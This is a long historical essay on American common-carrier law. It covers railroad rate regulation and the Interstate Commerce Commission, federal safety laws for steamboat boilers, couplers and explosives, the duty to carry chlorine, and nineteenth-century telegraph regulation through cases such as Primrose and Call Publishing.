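Most important freight crossed state lines. In 1877 the Supreme Court had allowed states to regulate railroads within their borders until Congress acted, even if the regulation had effects in other states. The Court withdrew that permission in its *Wabash* decision of October 1886. Justice Samuel Miller, who had joined the earlier judgments, admitted that the Court had given little attention to the interstate effects then.

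Miller argued that a trip from Illinois to New York was a single journey, and that trade would suffer if each state along the way could set its own terms. He also thought the Illinois law produced an unjust result. A railroad might be willing to carry Peoria's corn for 15 cents, but would have to charge 25 cents because it had charged Gilman that much. Illinois could still regulate trips that began and ended inside the state, but only Congress could regulate interstate trips. Waite and two other justices dissented.

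Congress was already working on a law. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* credits an 1886 Senate committee report, known as the Cullom Report, with swaying Congress. Shelby Cullom, the senator behind the report, had earlier worked on Illinois's railroad law. President Grover Cleveland signed the federal act on February 4, 1887, a little over three months after *Wabash*.

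The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 covered common carriers of any size that took people or goods between states by rail, or by rail and water under common management (National Archives, *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*). Railroads already had the legal status of common carriers, and the act gave them more specific duties and a supervisor.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required all charges to be "reasonable and just". Railroads could not give secret rebates, or favor one customer or town over another without good reason. They had to print their rates, display them in every depot and give ten days' notice of an increase. They could not charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one that included it, if both took place "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The act also banned pooling, in which rival railroads divided traffic or revenue so that none gained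 by cutting prices. It created an Interstate Commerce Commission of five members, no more than three from one party, to hear complaints and collect annual reports.

### Why the 1887 law was weak

The commission could investigate a railroad and order it to stop an unlawful practice. If the railroad refused, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order. The court presumed the commission's findings were correct, but the railroad could try to disprove them, and the case could then go to the Supreme Court.

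Congress had also not said who would decide what a reasonable rate was. The commission assumed that its power to declare a rate too high included the power to set the right one, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* (1897), known as the maximum rate case. The justices reasoned that judging whether a past charge was reasonable resembles the work of a court, but setting a future rate is lawmaking, and Congress must delegate that power in plain words.

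For example, if a railroad charged a dollar and the commission thought 80 cents was reasonable, the commission could condemn the dollar rate. The railroad could then charge 99 cents, and the customer would have to begin a new case.

A second decision in 1897 did similar damage to the rule on long and short hauls. The justices held that competition at the farther town could make its circumstances different from those of the nearer one. Since such competition was usually why railroads charged less for the longer haul, the rule rarely applied where shippers most wanted it. Fetter's *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued* shows that Congress deleted the rule's phrase about similar circumstances in 1910.

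Railroads could thus have a legal duty for years while the agency responsible for enforcing it had almost no means to do so. The National Archives considers the annual reports and the ban on special rates the most successful parts of the 1887 act, though deciding which rates were discriminatory remained hard.

### Control of prices, entry and earnings

The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power it had lacked to set maximum railroad rates, after a complaint and a hearing. The commission had previously had to sue a railroad that ignored an order. Under the act, its rate orders took effect unless a court suspended them, so a railroad that objected had to sue and charge the lower rate in the meantime. A 1910 law let the commission suspend rate increases before they took effect and extended its authority to telegraph and telephone companies.

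These laws protected customers from high prices but did little for railroads in financial trouble. The federal government took over the railroads in December 1917 to move troops and war supplies, and ran them until March 1920. Before the railroads returned to private control, Congress had to decide how to keep weak lines running alongside strong ones, since many towns depended on a weak line.

The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the commission far more control over railroads. It could set minimum as well as maximum rates, which let it stop price wars. It could also let railroads pool traffic, which the 1887 act had forbidden. Railroads needed its permission to issue securities and to build or close a line. *Munn* had left owners free to end their public duties by ending the public use of their property, and the rule on closing lines took much of that freedom from railroads.

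The commission also had to set rates that would let the railroads as a group earn a fair return on the value of their property. Because the same rates would enrich the stronger companies, the act limited what each one could keep. A railroad that earned more than 6 percent of the value of its property in a year had to pay half of the excess to a federal fund that made loans to railroads and put the other half in its own reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this "recapture" rule in 1924, but valuing every railroad proved slow and contentious, and Congress repealed the rule in 1933.

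### Carriers against their will

Railroads had offered to carry for the public before anyone regulated them. A clause in the Hepburn Act extended common carrier status to companies that had refused to carry for the public. It provided that all who moved oil between states by pipeline "shall be considered and held to be common carriers".

Congress wrote the clause because of Standard Oil. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in the *Pipe Line Cases* (1914), the company had come to control the only practical route for oil between the fields east of California and the Atlantic. It required producers to sell it their oil, more or less at its own price, instead of openly refusing to carry it. It then carried the oil as its own property, so on paper it had no transport customers and owed no one a carrier's duties.

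When the commission ordered the pipeline companies to file their rates, they sued, arguing that Congress was taking their property. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, answered that the companies already carried everybody's oil to market, and that Congress could require firms that were "common carriers in substance to become so in form". The act left them free to quit the business, but if they stayed, they could no longer require owners to sell them their oil before they would carry it.

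The Court exempted the Uncle Sam Oil Company, which pumped oil from its own wells in Oklahoma to its own refinery in Kansas and carried nothing for anyone else. Holmes wrote that this was no more transportation than a man pumping a pail of water from his well to his house. Chief Justice Edward White thought it was transportation, but he also thought that making such a company a carrier would take a private business for public use without paying for it. To decide who was covered, the Court looked beyond the words of the statute to whether a pipeline in fact moved other people's oil.

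Justice Joseph McKenna dissented. In *Munn* and the cases that followed it, he wrote, owners had chosen to serve the public, and the state had then regulated the terms. He could recall no case in which the law had compelled the service and then used that service to justify regulation. McKenna was right that this was new. Under common law, a firm could avoid a carrier's duties by choosing its customers one by one. The *Pipe Line Cases* show that a statute can remove that option, at least for a firm that controls the route and in practice handles everyone's goods.

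### Whom the commission served

The older account of railroad regulation is that farmers and merchants demanded protection from monopoly and eventually got it. Later historians and economists, among them Gabriel Kolko in the 1960s, argued that the railroads themselves wanted federal regulation. Price wars on routes between the big cities were ruining them, and their private agreements to keep rates up kept collapsing because any member could gain by secretly cutting its rates. A federal ban on secret rebates would enforce those agreements for them. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

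Some railroad leaders did talk this way. By 1884 Adams, the former Massachusetts commissioner, was a director of the Union Pacific. Technology Liberation Front's *big business vs regulation* (2008) quotes a letter in which he said that everything depended on the people who ran a commission, and that with the right ones "any bill would produce the desired results". The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* quotes Chauncey Depew, the New York Central's attorney, who became convinced that commissions were needed to protect "both the public and the railroads". Both works are hostile to regulation and quote selectively. The quotations show that some executives expected to be comfortable with a commission, but they are far from showing that these executives caused Congress to create one.

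The text of the 1887 act gives some support to both accounts. The ban on rebates helped railroads hold their prices, but the ban on pooling took away their main method of doing so. Railroads that wanted a legal cartel would hardly have asked for a ban on pooling. Kanazawa and Noll describe a third account from more recent research, in which a coalition of farmers and large railroads benefited. Farmers got some relief on short hauls, and large railroads got relief from price wars on long ones. These gains came at the expense of small railroads and the manufacturers who had enjoyed cheap long-distance rates. This account fits the evidence for 1887 better than either of the simpler ones.

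Illinois offers rarer evidence, because in 1870 its citizens voted separately on the constitutional articles that authorized regulation. Comparing the results by county, Kanazawa and Noll found that rural communities voted overwhelmingly in favor, whether they had one railroad or several. Support was clearly weaker in counties with no railroad, where voters had reason to fear that regulation would keep one from coming. Kanazawa and Noll found no sign that regulation slowed construction, and they conclude that, in Illinois at least, it was what its supporters said it was. The same may not hold for regulation by Congress, since a state had no power over the long-haul prices that the big railroads most wanted to steady.

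The capture account, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, is more persuasive by 1920. Minimum rates, approved pools and control over new lines shielded existing railroads from competition, whatever Congress intended. Kanazawa and Noll summarize research finding that after the First World War regulated rates diverged enough from costs to cause substantial waste.

### The partial retreat of 1980

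The commission's powers rested on the assumption that railroad customers had no alternative. Trucks and highways took many of those customers away, and by the 1970s several large railroads were bankrupt but still needed permission to change a rate or abandon a line. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with individual shippers, a practice the 1887 act was meant to prevent. McNish argues that the theory of natural monopoly was little help to the reformers of this period because they could not use it to predict which industries would have workable competition.

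Congress settled the matter for railroads partly by setting a threshold for rate review. A regulator can review whether a rate is reasonable only if the railroad dominates the market for that haul, and it cannot find dominance when the rate brings in less than 180 percent of the variable cost, the part of the cost that changes with traffic. If the variable cost of moving a ton is $20, the regulator cannot review a rate below $36. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed at the end of 1995, and a smaller agency, the Surface Transportation Board, took over its remaining work. Railroads still have a duty to serve, and the surviving rate rules most help customers in Gilman's old position, who have only one railroad and no river to ship by.

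## Railroad safety law, 1838 to 1920

As common carriers, railroads had a stricter duty to protect cargo than passengers. At common law, a carrier had to pay for goods it lost or damaged even if it had been careful. The main exceptions were acts of God, such as floods, and acts of a public enemy, which meant an invading army and not a thief. The carrier owed passengers the highest practicable care but did not guarantee their safety, so a railroad that had taken every precaution was not liable to an injured passenger.

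Railroad workers had neither protection. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, an injured worker had to sue, and usually lost if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the injury, or that the worker was partly at fault. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents at work led to any payment, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages. After a collision between freight cars, a railroad would owe a shipper the full value of damaged goods but might owe an injured brakeman nothing.

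Congress imposed duties to prevent accidents one hazard at a time, regardless of whether a firm had a monopoly or charged too much. It imposed them on steamboats in 1838, 49 years before it regulated railroad rates, and on railroads in 1893, six years after it regulated those rates.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat boilers usually burst at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that crews kept the fires going during stops to save time, but the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

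Alabama required inspections in 1826, and other western states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these laws applied only to travel within each state. Congress mostly reacted to disasters. When the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824 and killed 13 people, a House bill on high-pressure boilers did not pass. The *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and Congress passed a law within three months.

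The Steamboat Act of 1838, meant to protect passengers' lives, was the first federal safety regulation. Owners needed a license to carry goods or passengers by steam. To keep it, they had to have inspectors appointed by a federal judge check the hull every year and the boilers every six months. A crew member whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, a burst boiler counted as proof of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

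The act did not tell inspectors what to test for. Boat owners paid inspectors $5 per inspection, so a strict inspector had reason to fear losing work. Langlois et al. report that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a careful look at a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes the next law to seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in eight months. That toll is probably too high for explosions alone. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number may include fires and collisions.

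In August 1852 the U.S. Congress required inspectors of passenger steamers to test boilers by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, had a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test. Makers had to stamp their name and the quality of the iron on every plate. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and anyone who blocked a valve risked a $200 fine and eighteen months in prison.

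The 1852 act also required engineers and pilots to hold a license, renewable each year, which the inspectors could revoke for negligence. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors at $1,500 a year to oversee the local ones. The act also benefited owners. Western owners had wanted the government to pay for inspections, and some had pushed for the licensing of engineers. At the owners' urging, Congress also dropped the rule that treated an explosion as proof of negligence.

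The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers.

| Period | Federal law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None for most of the period | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 act | 9.3 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | 1852 act | 2.3 | 28 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, so a simple comparison would credit both laws. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found a large effect from the 1852 act but no measurable effect from the 1838 act. They tested for a similar break in 1848 and 1850 and found none, which supports the 1852 timing.

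Around 1850, boats were also adopting separate pumps that kept feeding the boiler at the dock, glass gauges that showed the water level, and stronger boiler heads. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the 1852 act there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with the actual rate of 2.2. For 1860, they estimate a rate of 3.7 without the act, compared with an actual 2.2. On these figures, much of the law's benefit came from getting boats to make improvements sooner than they otherwise would have.

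### Couplers and brakes

A brakeman joined American freight cars by standing between them, guiding an iron link into a socket as they met, and dropping a pin through it. ORHF, a railroad heritage group, puts his margin for error at inches or less. To slow the train, brakemen climbed onto the roofs of the moving cars and turned a hand brake on each one.

American railroads hauled mostly freight over long distances, so their crews coupled cars more often than British crews. In 1889 coupling killed 1.73 of every thousand American trainmen, by Aldrich's figures, compared with 0.94 in Britain. People judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that in 1893 one American trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

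Train wrecks had frightened the public for decades. A bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, killed 86 people in 1876, but no federal safety law followed. A steady toll of accidents among workers prompted the 1893 law. The Interstate Commerce Commission made that toll visible when it published its first accident figures in 1889–90, and the growing unions used it to press for legislation. Railroads generally objected to the cost, but by then several states had passed conflicting safety laws, and part of the industry preferred a single federal standard.

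The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* traces the first substantive federal railroad safety requirements to the Safety Appliance Act of March 2, 1893. From January 1, 1898, every car in interstate traffic had to have couplers that locked on contact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. Cars also needed handholds, and couplers had to be at a standard height. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. If illegal equipment injured a worker, the railroad could no longer argue that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

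The commission could extend the deadline, and at the railroads' request it did so, to August 1, 1900, more than seven years after the act passed. A 1903 act extended the requirements to cars that had been exempt because they were moving within one state, and required power brakes on half the cars in a train. The commission raised the share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad with defective safety equipment could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. For this equipment, workers now had nearly the same protection that freight owners had always had.

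McDonald reprints yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars, from which the rates below follow.

| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
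| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by more than three-quarters in fifteen years and the death rate by about 60 percent. The law does not explain all of this. The largest fall in deaths, from 310 to 181, came between 1893 and 1894, years before the deadline. A depression had begun, so railroads were moving less freight with about 20,000 fewer trainmen and had fewer cars to couple.

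Railroads also had commercial reasons to change. The new equipment let them move more freight with the same crews. ORHF cites an estimate that an average large railroad spent about $60,000 a year replacing links and pins. Air brakes were already spreading before the law. The Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* counts 7,224 cars with the Westinghouse automatic brake by 1880, and Aldrich dates wider adoption on freight cars from 1888.

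The remaining evidence favors the law. Coupling killed trainmen at the same rate in 1893 as in 1889, so early voluntary adoption had not visibly helped. Britain's coupling death rate fell by about a fifth between 1889 and 1901, while the American rate fell by more than half. Improved reporting probably made the American fall look smaller than it was. Railroads also constantly exchanged cars, which suggests that a mandate mattered. An automatic coupler kept a brakeman out of the gap only if the next car had one too, so a railroad that paid for new couplers on its own would have gained little until the others followed.

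Railroad work remained very dangerous overall. According to Aldrich, deaths from coupling and braking fell from 4.98 to 2.81 per thousand American trainmen between 1889 and 1901, but deaths from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54, offsetting nearly half of that decline.

### Reports, hours, liability and boilers

Trainmen's unions were impressed by the 1893 act and campaigned for more laws like it. Congress responded with a series of statutes, each aimed at a particular hazard or gap.

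The 1901 law on accident reports grew out of the 1893 act, because nobody could measure the effect of the new equipment without reliable figures. Interstate railroads had to report accidents to the commission, but the law was vague and gave the commission little power. The Accident Reports Act of 1910 required reports under oath on all collisions, derailments and other accidents that caused injury or damage, with a fine of up to $100 for each failure to report. It also let the commission investigate serious accidents and summon witnesses. Railroads disliked reporting but preferred one federal system to many state ones. Lawmakers have since written similar incident-reporting rules for AI.

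Better reporting can make an industry look more dangerous than before. By McDonald's figures, railroads reported 19 employee injuries for every employee death in 1907, 35 in 1911 and 46 in 1913. The true ratio probably did not rise that fast. Railroads had previously left out many minor injuries, and the 1910 act made them report more of them.

Congress passed the Hours of Service Act in 1907, after the commission reported in 1904 and 1905 that long shifts were causing accidents. President Theodore Roosevelt had urged limits in three messages to Congress, while the railroads argued that limits would be expensive and would delay the harvest. The act barred train crews from working more than 16 hours straight and required 10 hours' rest afterwards. Telegraph operators who directed trains from offices open day and night could work only 9 hours in 24. Employee deaths fell from 4,534 in 1907 to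 2,610 in 1909, then rose to 3,715 in 1913. The act's effect is hard to separate from changes in traffic, because a financial panic in 1907 had also reduced freight.

The employers' liability law of April 1908 addressed how little railroads paid when workers were killed. Congress had passed a broader version in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908 because it also covered workers who took no part in interstate commerce. The new act sharply limited the defenses a railroad could use when workers sued. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death, which had once cost a railroad perhaps $200, now cost about $2,000. Workers could also combine the new law with the older equipment rules, as a Tennessee railroad worker named Crockett did in a suit that reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

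Aldrich considers liability and workers' compensation laws far more important than most of the equipment rules that Congress passed after 1900, which addressed fairly minor risks. Once accidents became expensive, large companies set up safety departments and looked for hazards that no statute mentioned. Railroad employee death rates declined steadily after 1910, which fits this account. But several other laws took effect in the same years, so the evidence cannot show how much each one contributed.

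Congress regulated locomotive boilers last. The first American railroad worker to die on the job was a fireman on the *Best Friend of Charleston* in 1831. According to contemporary reports, he held down the safety valve because the noise annoyed him, and the boiler exploded. Congress began regulating steamboat boilers in 1838 but did not pass a Boiler Inspection Act for locomotives until February 1911, after the unions campaigned for it. A 1915 law extended federal inspection to other parts of the locomotive. Boiler accidents fell from 892 in 1915 to 83 in 1935, and deaths from 86 to 12, though the Depression had reduced traffic by then.

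The long gap between the two boiler laws reflects Congress's habit of regulating one hazard at a time. McDonald notes that the commission had no general authority over railroad safety. If an inspector saw a hazard that no statute covered, he could tell the railroad about it but could not require a fix. The Transportation Act of 1920 brought rate and safety regulation somewhat closer together by letting the commission order railroads to install automatic train control. Congress did not give a federal agency authority over all areas of railroad safety until 1970.

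### Cargo that railroads would rather refuse

A carrier's duty to serve can conflict with its duty to prevent accidents. Explosives were the clearest early example, because mines and construction sites needed them and the railroads had to carry them. According to a text on membership in the industry's Bureau of Explosives, now in the collections of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, railroads had this duty "however unwelcome".

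Railroads could require careful packing of hazardous goods, and the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote some of the first rules. Aldrich (2002), in *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*, found that the company had trouble enforcing them and that competition made it harder for one railroad to be strict alone. It pressed for rules binding the whole industry, and one of its executives, James McCrea, helped prepare a federal bill in 1904. In May 1905 a train struck dynamite at Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and the *New York Times* reported 20 dead and 100 hurt. The railroads' trade association then set up the Bureau of Explosives to inspect shipments and draft rules.

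In May 1908, the U.S. Congress passed an explosives act that kept the duty to carry but attached conditions to it. The act required the Interstate Commerce Commission to write rules for packing, marking, loading and handling, based on the "best known practicable means" of safety. The rules bound every common carrier that moved explosives between states by land. Carriers could not move explosives on vehicles carrying paying passengers, with small exceptions such as ammunition and signal flares. They could not move liquid nitroglycerin between states at all. Shippers had to label packages truthfully, and anyone who knowingly broke the law faced a fine of up to $2,000 or eighteen months in prison.

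The public had shown little interest in the transport of explosives, which caused only 132 of the more than 120,000 railroad deaths and injuries in 1907. The carriers wanted the law because it made shippers and rival railroads obey the rules that careful companies already followed. The commission supplied the legal authority while the industry's bureau did most of the inspecting and rule-writing, and the U.S. Congress later authorized the commission to use the bureau's services. This arrangement resembles regulatory capture, except that the industry had asked for stricter rules. Aldrich credits the bureau with the basis of all modern regulation of hazardous shipments.

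A century later the dispute was about chlorine, a gas that can kill people if a tank car leaks. In February 2009 the Union Pacific Railroad asked the Surface Transportation Board, the successor to the Interstate Commerce Commission, whether it had to quote rates for new chlorine shipments from Utah. The Surface Transportation Board (2009) described trips averaging 1,900 miles through two areas the government classed as high-threat and several other large cities. Union Pacific said chlorine was available nearer the customers.

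The Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration joined shippers in opposing Union Pacific's request, according to Watson's *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*. Only one other railroad, CSX, supported it. The board ruled that Union Pacific had to provide rates and service for chlorine from US Magnesium in Utah to Louisiana and Texas, according to Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009). The ruling followed long-standing precedent. In 1967 the Supreme Court called the carrier's obligation "comprehensive" and said that "exceptions are not to be implied", as quoted in a National Academies legal digest.

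A railroad that must carry dangerous cargo can still try to charge more for the risk. In January 2010 the Surface Transportation Board found that Union Pacific's rates for carrying chlorine to two towns in Arizona were unreasonably high, but let the railroad charge 356 percent of variable cost on one route and 346 percent on the other. On a shipment with a variable cost of $1,000, the railroad could charge up to about $3,500, roughly twice the level at which the board may begin to review a rate.

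Union Pacific's terms also required shippers of toxic gases to cover all liability from an accident except what the railroad's own negligence had caused. In April 2013 the Surface Transportation Board refused to declare these terms reasonable because they were too broad and the railroad had not justified them.

The limits of the duty are still unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, interprets it as letting railroads shape how they meet a request, as long as they do not flatly refuse without good cause. Mulvey and McBride (2020), one of them a former acting chairman of the board, want to keep the obligation but define it better. A flat refusal is still unlawful, even for a new railroad. James Riffin applied to buy and run a short stretch of industrial track on condition that he would never have to carry toxic gases. The board rejected his application, and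 the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013).

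## Telegraph companies, 1866 to 1912

Judges argued for half a century over whether carrying messages was like carrying freight. Telegraph companies strung wires along public roads and over other people's land, much as railroads laid track. But a railroad that lost a crate owed the owner its value, while a telegraph company that garbled a message had lost no property. The mistake could still cost more than any crate. In 1910 Congress classified telegraph companies as common carriers, but without all the liabilities carriers had traditionally borne.

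### Western Union and the Associated Press

Congress paid $30,000 in 1843 for Samuel Morse's first line, between Baltimore and Washington, but private firms built most of the rest. Nonnenmacher, in *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, counts ten firms with lines into New York City by 1851. Competition on the route to Buffalo cut rates by more than half. Service was unreliable because a message from Boston to St. Louis could pass over five companies' lines, and none took responsibility if it arrived garbled.

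Mergers eased that problem but reduced competition. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large rivals, which left it with over 90 percent of the market. A single company could run all the wires between two cities along one route and take responsibility for a message from end to end. It could also charge more, because a new competitor would have to build a network of similar reach. The average price of a message still fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, but 30 to 40 percent of the company's revenue was profit.

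Critics worried about Western Union's alliance with the Associated Press, an association of newspapers that gathered news jointly. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, the two shared a headquarters in New York. Western Union carried the association's news at rates no competitor could match, and the association protected Western Union from criticism in the press. Congress considered 96 bills and resolutions about the two between 1870 and 1910. Nonnenmacher finds that Western Union's lobbyists blocked almost all legislation, and that the few rules that passed either helped the company or went unenforced.

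### The Post Roads Act

The most important of those rules began as a proposal to help one would-be rival to Western Union, the National Telegraph Company. Honsowetz, of Bethany College, recounts that Senator John Sherman first wanted to give the company the exclusive right to build along the nation's post roads, the routes Congress had designated for the mail. Sherman argued that exclusive privileges would make it a stronger competitor. Senators from Iowa and California objected to favoring a single firm, so he opened the offer to any company that would accept the terms.

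Congress passed *An Act to aid in the Construction of Telegraph Lines*, better known as the Post Roads Act, on July 24, 1866. In it, Congress spelled out the bargain that Ray describes, which judges usually read into a charter. A telegraph company could run lines across federal land, along military and post roads, and over or under navigable waters, and could take timber and stone from public land. It could also claim up to 40 acres for a station, as long as its stations were at least 15 miles apart.

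In return, the companies had to send government messages ahead of all other business, at rates the Postmaster General set each year. After five years the United States could also buy the lines and property of any company that had accepted. Five appraisers would set the price, two chosen by the Postmaster General, two by the company, and the fifth by the other four. A company had to accept these conditions in writing before it used any of the privileges, so firms in effect chose whether to become quasi-public.

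The 1860 law behind the first telegraph line to the Pacific, reproduced in High Tech Forum's *The Pacific Telegraph Act 1860* (2024), already gave government messages priority. In 1872 Congress barred federal departments from paying any company that neglected or refused their telegrams, a penalty codified in *Title 65 Telegraphs*.

The Post Roads Act did not cap what ordinary customers paid or require a company to take their messages. Courts imposed the duty to take messages. Ray notes that in 1881 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a law giving a telegraph company the power of eminent domain, even though the law did not mention serving the public. The judges reasoned that a company accepting the power also accepted the duty to transmit every message offered to it.

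The act had mixed effects on competition. In 1877 the Supreme Court relied on it to override a Florida law that gave one company exclusive telegraph rights in two counties, a victory for Western Union, the firm Sherman had wanted to weaken. The act worked better against the monopoly in 1895, when the Court struck down an agreement giving Western Union exclusive use of the Union Pacific's right of way. Wolff argues in *The Telegraph Act of 1866* that historians dismiss the law too easily. By accepting its terms, Western Union did acknowledge that the federal government had an interest in how the telegraph served the public, but this placed little burden on the company for decades.

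### Why Britain bought its telegraphs

Britain went further when its Post Office took over the inland telegraphs, which Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 3* dates to February 5, 1870. Merchants and newspapers had complained for years of high charges, mistakes, delays and towns with no telegraph office. The Post Office already had a counter in nearly every town, and officials could point to cheaper state telegraphs on the Continent.

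A twenty-word telegram to anywhere in the United Kingdom then cost one shilling, about 24 cents. Ten words from New York to Chicago cost a dollar in 1870, though over a much greater distance. *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement in Great Britain and the United States* (Hochfelder, 2000) finds that the British service was inexpensive and accessible but soon ran a large deficit. It also held back the telephone. In 1880 a British court ruled that a telephone counted as a telegraph, which put telephones under the Post Office's monopoly.

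American reformers cited Britain's purchase of its telegraph companies when they argued for public ownership. The Post Roads Act had given the federal government the option to buy the American lines, but Congress never used it. The government controlled the wires for a year from 1918, but only as a wartime measure.

### First come, first served

Fair service on a railroad mostly meant fair rates and enough cars, but on a telegraph line it also meant a fair place in the queue. In a case Ray describes, a California creditor telegraphed a claim on a bankrupt company's assets in 1859. The message arrived 23 hours late, after other creditors had claimed everything.

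States regulated the order in which telegraph companies sent messages. New York's 1848 law required companies to send messages in the order they received them, with a $100 penalty for each violation, but allowed exceptions for newspapers sending news of general interest. Other states adopted similar rules. The Post Roads Act added another exception by giving government messages priority.

A rule about the order of messages does not help much if the line is always overloaded. In *Leavell v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1895), the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that a telegraph company must have enough facilities to handle all the business offered at the places where it had offices, and called this a public duty that came with its franchise.

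Nonnenmacher considers state regulation largely futile because most important messages crossed state lines. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Indiana could not apply its law on prompt and impartial service to the delivery of a message in Iowa. But states kept some power. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. James* (1896), the Court upheld a Georgia law that set a $100 penalty for failing to transmit and deliver messages with due diligence, even for messages from other states.

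### One dot and $20,000

The California court ruled for the late creditor. It saw no legal difference between carrying a message along a wire and carrying a package along a road. Other courts disagreed. Ray cites a New York case in which an order to buy $700 of gold reached the brokers as one for $7,000. The judges thought it close to absurd to call a bearer of "mere verbal messages" a common carrier.

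The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894). On June 16, 1887, Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, sent his buying agent in Kansas a message in a private code, in which "bay" meant "I have bought" and "quo" meant 500,000 pounds. An operator wrote down "buy" instead of "bay", because the Morse codes for "a" and "u" differed by only one dot. The agent took the message as an order and bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

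The telegram had cost Primrose $1.15. On the back of the form, Western Union offered to repeat a message back to the sending office for an additional half of the price, and limited its liability for unrepeated messages to the price paid. For a repeated message it would pay at most fifty times the charge, which here was less than $100. Full protection required insurance, which cost 2 percent of the amount covered for distances over 1,000 miles. Covering $20,000 would have cost $400, more than double Primrose's telegraph bill for that month.

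Justice Horace Gray, writing for the Court, agreed that telegraph companies exercised a "public employment" and were "bound to serve all customers alike", but held that they were not common carriers. A carrier holds the goods, can see roughly what they are worth, and has a chance to steal them, so the law makes it insure them. A telegraph company holds nothing it could steal and converts the message into signals that are easy to get wrong. Only the sender knows what the message is worth, and a sender who uses a code deliberately hides its value. Primrose could recover only the $1.15 he had paid to send his message.

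Maine's highest court had taken the other side in an earlier case, which Primrose's lawyers quoted. Telegraph companies chose the business, controlled the operators and instruments, and took payment in advance. The Maine judges asked why customers should pay extra to protect themselves from the company's own carelessness. Customers also could not find out where an error had happened, since only the company could trace the message.

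Gray's argument about value is stronger than his argument about theft. A sender who knows that $20,000 depends on a word can judge better than the company whether checking it is worth 58 cents. In his argument about theft, Gray overlooks how an operator could use the information in a message. A clerk who read a merchant's order could trade ahead of it, and many states made it a crime for telegraph employees to disclose messages.

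### The two newspapers of Lincoln, Nebraska

*Primrose* settled what a telegraph company owed when it made a mistake, but not whether it could charge some customers more than others when no statute applied. A newspaper raised that question in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901). The *Lincoln Daily Call* and the *Nebraska State Journal* both received Associated Press news over Western Union's wires. The *Call* paid $5 a month for each 100 words a day, or $75 a month for 1,500 words a day. The *Journal* paid $1.50 for each 100 words, so 1,500 words a day would have cost $22.50 a month at its rate.

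Western Union argued that no law governed the difference in its charges. It said that Nebraska could not regulate news sent across state lines, that Congress could but had not, and that there was no federal common law. Justice David Brewer called this conclusion "startling" in his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He held that common law principles governed interstate business wherever Congress had not changed them. Under those principles, companies that used powers such as eminent domain owed everyone equal rights in service and charges.

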